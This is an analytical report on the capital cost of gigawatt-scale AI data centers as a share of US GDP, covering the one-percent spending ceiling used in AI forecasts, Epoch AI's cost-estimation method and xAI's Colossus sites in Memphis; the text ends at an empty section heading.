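# What Gigawatt-Scale AI Clusters Cost as a Share of National GDP

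## The one-percent ceiling and how a cluster is measured against GDP

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips at one location, wired together so they can work on a single job. Developers use clusters to train AI models and then to run them for customers. A cluster sits inside a data center site, or campus, which is one or more buildings close together under one operator, with their own power equipment and cooling. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt of electricity. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts New York City's average power use at 5.7 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt site needs about a sixth as much power as the city. Such a site costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip.

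Sums of that size are hard to judge by themselves, so people often divide them by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Some forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive also use this ratio, assuming that nobody will ever spend more than about one percent of the largest economy's GDP on training a single model. Rising spending is one of the main sources of growth in computing power, and under that assumption it will soon end if developers are already close to the limit but can continue for years if they are far below it.

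### Why forecasts limit the cost of a training run

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or improves an AI model. Forecasters care about its size because models have tended to improve in a fairly regular way as developers trained them with more computation, and because computation is easy to count. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step.

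Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* when a developer might first be able to afford the computation for a transformative model. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, divides Cotra's model into two parts. The first estimates how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra based this on six comparisons with biology, which give very different estimates. The computation that a human brain performs from birth to age 32 gives an estimate of about 10^28 operations, after some adjustment, while the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons gives about 10^41. The second part is affordability, which depends on three trends. Algorithms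 become more efficient, halving the computation needed for the same result every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen roughly a millionfold. Developers also become willing to spend more on a single run.

Spending needs a limit more urgently than the other two because it was changing fastest. Cotra expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, which implied that spending would double every six months or so until then. At that pace, another seven and a half years would bring fifteen more doublings and raise the cost to almost $33 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. Lennart Heim, who led work on the governance of computing power at the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s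 (Fortune, 2024). Growth in spending therefore has to slow at some point, and a forecast that runs to 2100, as Cotra's does, has to assume where.

That assumption changes the forecast dates considerably. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people, about half of them "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, answered questions about long-range risks. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses the superforecasters' median answers as inputs to Cotra's model. Those answers implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, while the corresponding figure for Cotra was 2.5 years. Using all the tournament's inputs moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and slower spending growth contributed more to that change than any other input.

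### From $1 billion in 2025 to one percent of GDP

Cotra based her spending path on what companies could plausibly raise. Hadshar quotes the relevant passages. In 2020 Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. She thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars with little more than promising research to show for it. A $1 billion run by 2025 would continue the same pace. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she called that run a little less likely.

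For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company could spend if it thought it could build a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Amazon and Facebook each had more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion. Cotra supposed that a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for such a project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving, and guessed that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project.

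She estimated that a full project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, costs between 2 and 10 times as much as the computation for the final run. That left about $100 billion of that money for the final run in 2040.

An increase from $1 billion to $100 billion over 15 years is a hundredfold, or a doubling every 2.26 years. Cotra gives the doubling time as about two years, and Epoch AI also reports two years. Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5 years, apparently to allow for the slower growth that Cotra expected later. In Cotra's model, the doubling time lengthens until spending on the largest run grows only as fast as the GDP of the largest national economy, at about 3 percent a year. Spending is capped at one percent of that GDP throughout.

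In Cotra's model, the one-percent ceiling doesn't constrain spending until the 2040s. One percent of US GDP was about $233 billion in 2021. If that amount grows by 3 percent a year, and spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, the two meet around 2043. With the exact doubling time they meet around 2045, and any slowdown in spending growth near the ceiling would push the date back further. A run that cost one percent of GDP in the early 2030s would be more than ten years ahead of her schedule.

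### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents

The one-percent figure comes from two American projects: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Cotra used them as examples of how much a rich country has been willing to spend on one technology. She counted each project's cost over several years, while Berg and Ho give the share of GDP at the peak.

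| Project | Cost over several years, as a share of one year's GDP (Cotra) | Average per year | Share of GDP at the peak (Berg and Ho) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.7% over five years | 0.34% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 3.6% over its four peak years | 0.9% | 0.8% (all of NASA) |

People usually cite the last column, which shows peak annual spending. Neither country-sized effort stayed at that level for long. In the Apollo row, Berg and Ho's peak is lower than the yearly average implied by Cotra's total, even though it includes everything the United States spent on NASA. An average cannot exceed a peak, so the two sources must count either the costs or the GDP differently, and these shares are rough.

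One percent of GDP is slightly more than Apollo's share in its peak year and two and a half times the Manhattan Project's, but well below the full cost of either. The ceiling therefore looks high or low depending on whether one compares a training run with a year of Apollo or with the whole program.

One reason to think Cotra's one-percent ceiling is too high is that it covers only the computation for a single training run, whereas Apollo's budget also paid for engineers, factories, launch pads and failed prototypes. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, then a run at the ceiling belongs to a project that costs 2 to 10 percent of a year's GDP. The low end of that range is above the Manhattan Project's total, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's. Hadshar reached a similar judgement for different reasons in a follow-up post, *Who's right about inputs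 to the biological anchors model*. She thought the two precedents made a reasonable upper bound but a poor central estimate, because governments might never organise an effort of that kind and a company could spend one percent of GDP only if wealth had become very concentrated.

Some participants in the forecasting tournament disagreed, arguing that if AI speeds up the economy or its own development, spending on a run has no obvious upper limit. The precedents do have a weakness, because the US government paid for both projects and did not expect customers to pay it back. The companies that build AI clusters do expect customers to pay them back, so they could justify spending more than one percent of GDP if the models earn enough, and much less if the models disappoint investors. Heim told Fortune that for a run at one percent of GDP "the capabilities need to be quite good".

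The one-percent figure is a round number a little above two historical peaks, not a result derived from a theory of investment, and it became influential because later work adopted it. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) followed Cotra in treating one percent of US GDP as an important threshold and estimated when the most expensive training run would cross it. A simple extrapolation from 124 AI systems, across which training costs had roughly tripled each year, gave 2032. The institute's best guess assumed slower growth, of about 1.6 times a year from $380 million in 2025, and gave 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. The wide interval reflects how uncertain it was in 2023 when, or whether, spending would reach the ceiling.

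### The one-percent line in late 2026

The FRED page *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines GDP as what all the goods and services made within the United States are worth at market prices, whoever owns the businesses that make them. GDP is a flow, meaning an amount per unit of time. US statisticians publish it every quarter at an annual rate, which shows what the total would be if that quarter's activity continued for a year, according to a note in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Visual Essay* (2026). The price of a data center is in current dollars, so it should be compared with GDP in current dollars, which is not adjusted for inflation.

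Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page that republishes the official series, puts current-dollar GDP at $32,563 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $33,010 billion for the third. The step between them matches the annual growth rate of 5.6 percent in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which came out on October 29. Four weeks later the bureau raised that rate to 6.2 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). To turn an annual rate into one quarter's growth, one takes the fourth root:

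$32,563 billion × 1.062^(1/4) ≈ $33,056 billion

US GDP is about $33.06 trillion a year, so one percent is **$331 billion** and a tenth of a percent is $33 billion.

This number is firm enough to compare with cluster costs. The November revision moved the one-percent line by less than half a billion dollars. Using actual output over the four quarters to September 2026 instead, which averaged $32.2 trillion at an annual rate, would put the line at $322 billion. That is a difference of less than 3 percent, much smaller than the uncertainty in the price of any large AI site.

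At this level of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share corresponds to $132 billion a year and Apollo's to $264 billion. Berg and Ho give $122 billion and $244 billion because they used the smaller GDP of mid-2025. One percent of GDP was $233 billion in 2021 and has risen by more than 40 percent since then, with a good part of the rise due to inflation. A site's price should therefore be compared with GDP from about the same year.

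A cluster's share of GDP measures the relative size of its cost, not how much the site adds to US output. GDP excludes what other countries produce, and AI hardware comes largely from abroad. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton wrote that AI investment was booming in the third quarter of 2026, but imports absorbed much of the money, so the net contribution to GDP was more modest. A site that costs 0.1 percent of GDP may therefore raise GDP by much less than that.

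### The price of a site, a year's spending and the cost of a run

Three different amounts of money can be set against the one-percent line, and they give very different answers for the same cluster.

The capital cost of a site is the full cost of putting it into operation: land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, servers and networking. It is a stock that builds up over the whole period of construction. Yearly spending on the site is a flow, and it compares more directly with GDP or with spending in the peak years of Apollo than capital cost or the cost of a training run does. The cost of a training run is the value of the computing used to train one model, and Cotra's ceiling applies to this cost.

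If a site costs $40 billion to build, its capital cost is 0.12 percent of one year's GDP, or about an eighth of the one-percent line. If the owner spreads the spending evenly over two years, it comes to $20 billion a year, or 0.06 percent of GDP. A three-month training run costs even less because the owner keeps the machines afterward. If the hardware lasts two years, as Epoch AI assumed, the run uses up an eighth of the hardware's price. Here that is less than $5 billion before electricity, or about 0.015 percent of GDP, an eighth of the share for the full capital cost.

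The gap grows with the scale of the project. Berg and Ho imagine a national AI project that spends $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as Apollo at its peak, for three years and then uses all the hardware for one 100-day run. The total comes to $732 billion, or about 2.4 percent of 2025 GDP, which is above the ceiling even though annual spending stays below one percent throughout. The cost of the run itself is far below the ceiling, because it uses only 100 days of the hardware's working life of several years.

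Capital cost is the figure that companies and journalists publish most often, and it gives the highest share of the three. It is useful as an upper bound because a run that stays within one cluster cannot use up more than the cluster's purchase price, apart from electricity and staff. If a site costs less than $331 billion, a run on it almost certainly costs less than one percent of GDP, whatever one assumes about the life of the chips. A site that costs more could still host only runs that cost a small fraction of that amount.

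Many of the largest announced sums are for programmes, which are sets of sites under one name and one budget. Stargate, the best-known example, has an announced budget of $500 billion, or 1.5 percent of annual US GDP. The money covers several sites and several years of construction, so the budget can exceed the one-percent ceiling even if each site costs much less. To compare a cluster with the ceiling, one has to separate the cost of its own site from the programme's total.

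## How the cost of a gigawatt site is estimated

Companies that build AI clusters rarely publish the full cost of a site. They may announce the budget of a whole program, the size of a loan, or the cost of the buildings without the chips. Most figures for the capital cost of one site are therefore outside estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

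According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers estimate how much power the computers at a site can draw, then multiply that by a fixed price per watt. Nearly all the investigation goes into the power figure. Because all the estimates use the same price per watt, any error in it affects every one of them.

### From cooling equipment to electrical power

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site that draws a gigawatt has to get rid of roughly a gigawatt of heat. The cooling equipment is too big to fit indoors, so it usually stands beside the buildings or on their roofs. From above, it looks like rows of rectangular boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI buys satellite images sharp enough to show single fans, identifies the type of cooling and counts the units. Coarser images, which are free and frequent, show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

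Air-quality permits fill some of the gaps. Most data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and the owner needs a permit that lists how many there are and how large. The generators' total capacity often matches the most power the site can draw, but this is less and less true of the largest AI sites, so the researchers check the estimate against other evidence.

A statistical model then turns the cooling equipment into a number. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating the heat a unit can remove to features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Two formulas do the rest:

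IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, and facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the computing hardware, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value at a particular site.

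One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts at standard conversion rates.

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed, and the researchers can then calculate the power without looking at the cooling:

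IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 allows for IT equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but chip counts are harder to find, so it often uses them as a check.

### From power to a price

The last step is a single multiplication:

Capital cost = IT power × $38 billion per gigawatt

The rate in use in December 2026 for a gigawatt of server power includes $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, which covers land and utility works such as substations. A gigawatt of facility power costs less, typically about $30 billion, because some of that power runs the cooling rather than the servers.

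The rate comes from published price estimates rather than builders' invoices. Epoch AI also models the costs of a typical one-gigawatt data center owned by a US hyperscaler. The computers in the model are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, which each hold 72 Blackwell chips, at prices estimated by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Construction costs come from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, with a premium of 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling. The model leaves out on-site power plants because it assumes the grid supplies all the electricity. A developer that installs its own gas turbines would probably pay more.

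The owner of a site hasn't necessarily paid its full capital cost by the time it opens, because loans may take many years to repay.

### The change from $44 billion to $38 billion

Epoch AI used a higher rate when it opened the database in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The change to the later rate looks like a price cut of 14 percent in about a year. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had no entry explaining the change.

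The likeliest explanation is that the price stayed the same and the unit changed. The $44 billion was the cost per gigawatt of "server power", and IT power is 1.14 times server power. Dividing by 1.14 gives:

$44 billion ÷ 1.14 ≈ $38.6 billion

The two parts become $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion, close to today's $26 billion and $12 billion. The cost per gigawatt of facility power also supports this explanation. It was $29 billion in the institute's November 2025 newsletter and is about $30 billion now, whereas a real price cut of 14 percent would have lowered it to about $25 billion.

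Epoch AI also seems to have changed how it lists each site's power. In November 2025 its database tracked facility power. In the October and November 2026 entries in *AI data centers updates*, each site costs about $38 million per megawatt listed, so the megawatts must now be IT power. Epoch AI had expected OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to pass one gigawatt in July 2026, but the database listed it at 824 megawatts that November. Most of that gap comes from the switch to IT power, so old and new entries are comparable only after conversion.

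### What "one gigawatt" means for the price

Suppose a company announces a one-gigawatt site and doesn't say what the gigawatt measures. The table uses the December 2026 rate and annual US GDP of $33.06 trillion.

| If the gigawatt is | IT power | Capital cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.00 GW | $38.0 billion | 0.115% |
| Facility power, with a peak PUE of 1.2 | 0.83 GW | $31.7 billion | 0.096% |
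| Facility power, with a peak PUE of 1.4 | 0.71 GW | $27.1 billion | 0.082% |

The same announcement can therefore mean a site that costs $27 billion or $38 billion. Estimates can also go wrong by applying the $38 billion cost per gigawatt of IT power to facility power. A site with one gigawatt of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has 1.4 gigawatts of facility power, so this method gives $53 billion, which is $15 billion too much.

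Some companies publish power figures without saying whether they mean IT power or facility power. In April 2026, a post by Oracle, which runs the Abilene site with OpenAI, implied that 200 megawatts was in operation there. Epoch AI interpreted this as IT power, equivalent to about 300 megawatts of facility power. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 200 megawatts costs $7.6 billion, but mistaking the 300 megawatts for IT power would give $11.4 billion.

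### How far off the power estimates are

Epoch AI finds that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cost is proportional to power, so the same factor applies to cost estimates. An estimate of $38 billion has an 80 percent range of about $27 billion to $53 billion, or 0.08 to 0.16 percent of GDP. Confusing IT power with facility power is an avoidable mistake that can shift an estimate by just as much.

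The specifications of cooling products allow for larger errors than this. A unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the estimates have been closer. They were nearly perfect in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Those comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the same reference data to tune it.

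The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building much too small to use that much power. Using several independent sources makes such errors less likely. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

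The factor of 1.4 covers only Epoch AI's uncertainty about a site's power, not errors in the $38 billion rate. A site's cost could be well outside the range if its hardware or buildings were unusually expensive.

### One price for every chip and every year

Epoch AI applies the same rate to every site, regardless of its chips or opening date, because IT hardware makes up about two thirds of the capital cost and the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Newer chips cost more but also use more power.

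Because cost is estimated from a site's power, revising the estimate of its chips doesn't by itself change the cost estimate. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate of the mix of chips in Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China. It cut the site's estimated computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Estimated power fell by only 1 percent, to 197 megawatts, so the estimated cost stayed at about $7.5 billion.

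The rate is probably least accurate for sites that differ most from the US hyperscaler in the model. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction in China at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt, about half of Epoch AI's $12 million. Companies that use their own chips, as Amazon does at its New Carlisle campus in Indiana, avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) suggests that computing without Nvidia's chips might cost up to 25 percent less.

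**Nvidia's own figures**

Nvidia's calls with investors provide the closest thing to an official price per gigawatt. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in November, an analyst cited estimates of its sales per gigawatt ranging from $25 billion to $40 billion and asked which was right. Chief executive Jensen Huang answered that the figure was $20 billion to $25 billion for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and about $30 billion for Blackwell. He expected it to be higher for Rubin, the next generation.

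Nine months later, on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), NVIDIA gave figures of $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin chips with a new processor, Vera. Huang added that the total cost of a gigawatt, including what other suppliers earn, had risen from about $30 billion five years earlier to $60 billion.

The Blackwell figures, $25 billion and $30 billion, are close to the $26 billion that Epoch AI estimates for servers and networking. This supports the rate only weakly, because the institute's price and Nvidia's figure describe the same generation of hardware. The $40 billion Vera Rubin figure fits badly, since Nvidia's products alone would cost more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire site.

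There are reasons to discount the $40 billion. Nvidia called it a revenue opportunity, so it applies to a customer that buys everything the company offers. It includes chips from Groq, which makes processors for very fast responses, but Huang said on the same call that the vast majority of data centers would use only the standard Vera Rubin racks. He was also speaking to investors, which gave him an incentive to emphasize rising sales per gigawatt. He did not say whether he meant a gigawatt of IT power or of facility power. If he meant facility power, $60 billion would correspond to $72 billion to $84 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

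Part of the increase could also come from Nvidia selling parts that customers used to buy elsewhere, which would raise its revenue without raising the price of a site. But if Huang's totals are right, this can't be the main explanation, because those totals doubled too.

**An estimate from the parts of a rack**

Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated the cost of a Vera Rubin site from its components in June 2026. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese-language article on the research by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), gives the calculation. A rack draws 220 kilowatts and costs about $9.1 million, including nearly $4 million for its 72 Rubin chips. Racks use about 78 percent of a site's electricity, so one gigawatt of facility power supports about 3,557 racks, which cost $32.3 billion. Land, buildings and electrical and mechanical equipment add $15 billion, bringing the total to $47.3 billion.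 Bernstein's figure for Blackwell was about $40.5 billion.

| Estimate | Hardware | Cost per gigawatt | Type of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | Any | $38 billion | IT |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | Any | about $30 billion | Facility |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Blackwell | $40.5 billion | Facility |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | $47.3 billion | Facility |
| NVIDIA, August 2026 | Current | $60 billion | Not stated |

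Bernstein's figures are comparable with Epoch AI's $30 billion, not its $38 billion, because both are for facility power. Bernstein's are 35 percent higher for Blackwell and 58 percent higher for Vera Rubin. Part of the gap arises because Bernstein assumes that less electricity goes to overheads, which leaves room for more racks. In its estimate, servers get 78 percent of facility power, compared with only about 69 percent under Epoch AI's ratios. If the 78 percent holds for both generations, the gaps in cost per gigawatt reaching the servers shrink to about 20 percent and 40 percent.

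Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, puts the cost at $47 billion per gigawatt and the yearly power bill at $1.3 billion, according to *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026). Bernstein had published the same two numbers less than two weeks earlier, so Foxconn was probably repeating them rather than making its own estimate. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana implies a cost of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, which is closer to Bernstein's figure than to Epoch AI's.

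Higher memory prices explain much of the increase. Bernstein expected the fast memory used in AI chips to rise from about $17 to about $53 per gigabyte by 2027. It thought that widely reported rack prices of about $8 million were based on outdated memory prices. In August NVIDIA told investors that memory cost more than it had expected and that its own price increases would take effect in early 2027. Memory prices have fallen sharply after past shortages, so some of the increase may reverse.

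**Construction costs**

The $12 billion for construction is also uncertain. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that standard data centers cost $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, while buildings designed for dense AI hardware cost $20 million or more. If construction cost $20 million per megawatt and server prices stayed the same, Epoch AI's rate would rise from $38 billion to $46 billion per gigawatt. The property firm JLL forecasts a global average of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, but that average covers all kinds of data centers.

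Better data may not exist yet. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by Turner & Townsend, the consultancy whose index Epoch AI uses, describes costs as broadly stable for ordinary cloud data centers but widely variable for AI sites, which lack extensive global data for comparison. The budget for a single project can also change a lot. According to Tolomia, a campus for Oracle in Michigan had an estimated cost of $7 billion in 2025 but needed $16 billion of financing by April 2026. The developer didn't explain the difference.

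**Which sites the flat rate suits**

The $38 billion rate is a reasonable, though perhaps low, estimate for sites that opened by the end of 2026. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin only in August and expected it to make up about 20 percent of data center revenue in the following quarter. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use about three months after they are sold, so most of the hardware running in December was Blackwell or older.

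The rate is probably too low for sites that will open in 2027 or later with Vera Rubin. Adding the 40 percent gap with Bernstein brings it to about $53 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or 0.16 percent of US GDP, and Huang's $60 billion is 0.18 percent. A gigawatt at $30 billion in 2021 would have cost 0.13 percent of that year's GDP, so Huang's figure is double that in dollars but only about 40 percent higher as a share of GDP.

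## Colossus in Memphis

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are AI data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. Elon Musk's company xAI built them to train its Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI. At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the most of any AI data center known to Epoch AI.

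Most owners of large clusters disclose little about them. SpaceX had to disclose more in the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives chip counts, power figures and the AI business's capital spending. It doesn't give a price for either site, but readers can use it to check outside estimates better than they can for most clusters.

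### Colossus 1

In 2024 xAI leased a closed Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. It brought the first 100,000 H100 chips online in 122 days, and they drew about 130 megawatts. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (Measured AI) reports that a second phase doubled the number of chips in about 92 days. The site now holds more than 220,000 chips from several Nvidia generations.

xAI saved time by reusing a building and by not waiting for a grid connection. Utilities had suggested that a connection would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site at the peak. Colossus 1 has since obtained about 300 megawatts of grid power, and xAI has removed most of the turbines.

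Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $12.9 billion for 340 megawatts of IT power, or 0.039 percent of US GDP. Before a third substation came into use in late 2025, the estimate was $10.2 billion for 268 megawatts. SpaceX bought the building and its land in May 2026 for $185 million, equal to 1.4 percent of the $12.9 billion estimate.

A board memo from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's wholesale power supplier, gives a much lower figure of $5 billion, most likely because it describes the site at its original size. At the rate implied by the $38 billion figure, the first 100,000 chips and their share of the site would cost about $5.6 billion.

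### Colossus 2, stage by stage

In February 2025 xAI paid $79.9 million for a warehouse and two neighboring properties about eight miles from Colossus 1. It later bought a second warehouse across the road, in Mississippi, and a former Duke Energy power station nearby. Measured AI calls the Mississippi warehouse Colossus 3, but this report counts both warehouses as Colossus 2 because they are a few hundred feet apart. Epoch AI normally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center.

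Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a cost for each stage up to June 2026 and a projection for early 2027. The November cost in the table is 1,246 megawatts multiplied by the same $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Date | IT power | Estimated capital cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion | 0.028% |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion | 0.056% |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 0.108% |
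| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | $47.3 billion | 0.143% |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion | 0.175% |

The site's power quadrupled in the eight months to June 2026. It passed one gigawatt of IT power sometime between June and November, when its cost reached about a seventh of one percent of national GDP.

The February projection depends on a third building and extra cooling. Based on the building plans, Epoch AI expects permanent cooling for only about 1,390 megawatts, so xAI would need mobile coolers to reach 1.5 gigawatts. Without them, the site would cost about $53 billion, or 0.16 percent of GDP.

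### Chips and power in the SpaceX filing

SpaceX describes Colossus 2 in three stages. The first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 chips and draws 210 megawatts, and the second has 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips and draws 220 megawatts. A further expansion was to add at least 220,000 GB300 chips and more than 400 megawatts, bringing the total to about 440,000 chips and 830 megawatts.

These numbers agree almost perfectly with the estimates in the table, because Epoch AI used them. It read the company's "compute power" as the power of the AI servers alone and multiplied by its usual factor of 1.14:

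830 MW × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are right. Satellite images provide a more independent test. By June the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 megawatts. These figures are 10 percent and 5 percent below 946 megawatts, well within the usual error of such estimates.

SpaceX also reports the total "nameplate compute draw" of its data centers, which is the number of installed chips multiplied by the full power draw of each, excluding cooling and power distribution losses. The total was 1.0 gigawatt on March 31, 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 1.4 gigawatts for the second quarter. The outside estimates for the two sites add up to 0.83 gigawatts in early April and 1.29 gigawatts in June.

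The company's totals are probably higher because it counts chips once they are installed, even if they aren't running yet. In a lawsuit over the gas turbines, xAI said Colossus 2 had about 550,000 chips in June, a quarter more than the estimated 440,000. At the power per chip implied by the filing, 550,000 chips would draw about 1.04 gigawatts. Colossus 1 adds 0.3 gigawatts, bringing the total close to the reported 1.4. If this explanation is right, xAI had already installed much of the June-to-November increase by the middle of the year, and the June cost in the table is up to $9 billion too low.

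### What SpaceX has spent

The filing lists capital spending for SpaceX's AI business separately, most of which has gone into data centers. This spending was $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* reports another $15.8 billion for the second quarter, bringing the total from 2023 through June 2026 to $42.3 billion.

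That is 13 percent less than the $48.7 billion estimated for both sites in June. Construction costs may explain the gap, since the $38 billion rate allows $12 million per megawatt for construction, whereas xAI moved into existing buildings. SpaceX states only that construction at Colossus 2 cost considerably less than industry benchmarks. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the usual cost.

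The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt can't include the computers. At that rate, the two clusters' 430 megawatts would cost $1.2 billion, slightly less than one month of Anthropic's rent, which is consistent with Morningstar's suggestion that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in less than a month. But servers and networking for the same clusters would cost nearly $13 billion at the usual rate.

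The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt may be too low even as a construction cost. Memphis issued a building permit for $1.8 billion of alterations to the main Colossus 2 building, which supports about 450 megawatts. That is $4 million per megawatt, still a third of the usual figure.

The next table compares actual spending with two estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 together. The lower estimate uses the usual hardware price of $26 million per megawatt but $2.7 million for construction, assuming the factory conversion at Colossus 1 was equally cheap.

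| Date | Usual construction cost | xAI's construction cost | SpaceX's AI capital spending to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | $31.5 billion | $23.8 billion | $26.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $48.7 billion | $36.9 billion | $42.3 billion |

Actual spending falls between the two estimates both times. It is an imperfect measure of what the sites cost because it includes deposits on equipment for later stages, some power equipment and whatever SpaceX spent on the social network X. It also leaves out equipment that SpaceX rents, unless SpaceX treats the lease as a loan. SpaceX does this for most of the deals in which the investment firm Valor Equity Partners buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI, so it keeps those chips on its own books, along with about $9 billion of debt.

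If xAI had already installed 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 by June, even the lower estimate would rise to about $44 billion, slightly more than SpaceX had spent. The usual rate therefore seems somewhat high for Colossus, mainly because xAI built it cheaply. At xAI's own construction cost, Colossus 2 would have cost about $36 billion by late November rather than $47 billion.

The $15.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $63 billion a year, or 0.19 percent of GDP. That is about a quarter of NASA's share at the peak of Apollo.

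### The gas turbines

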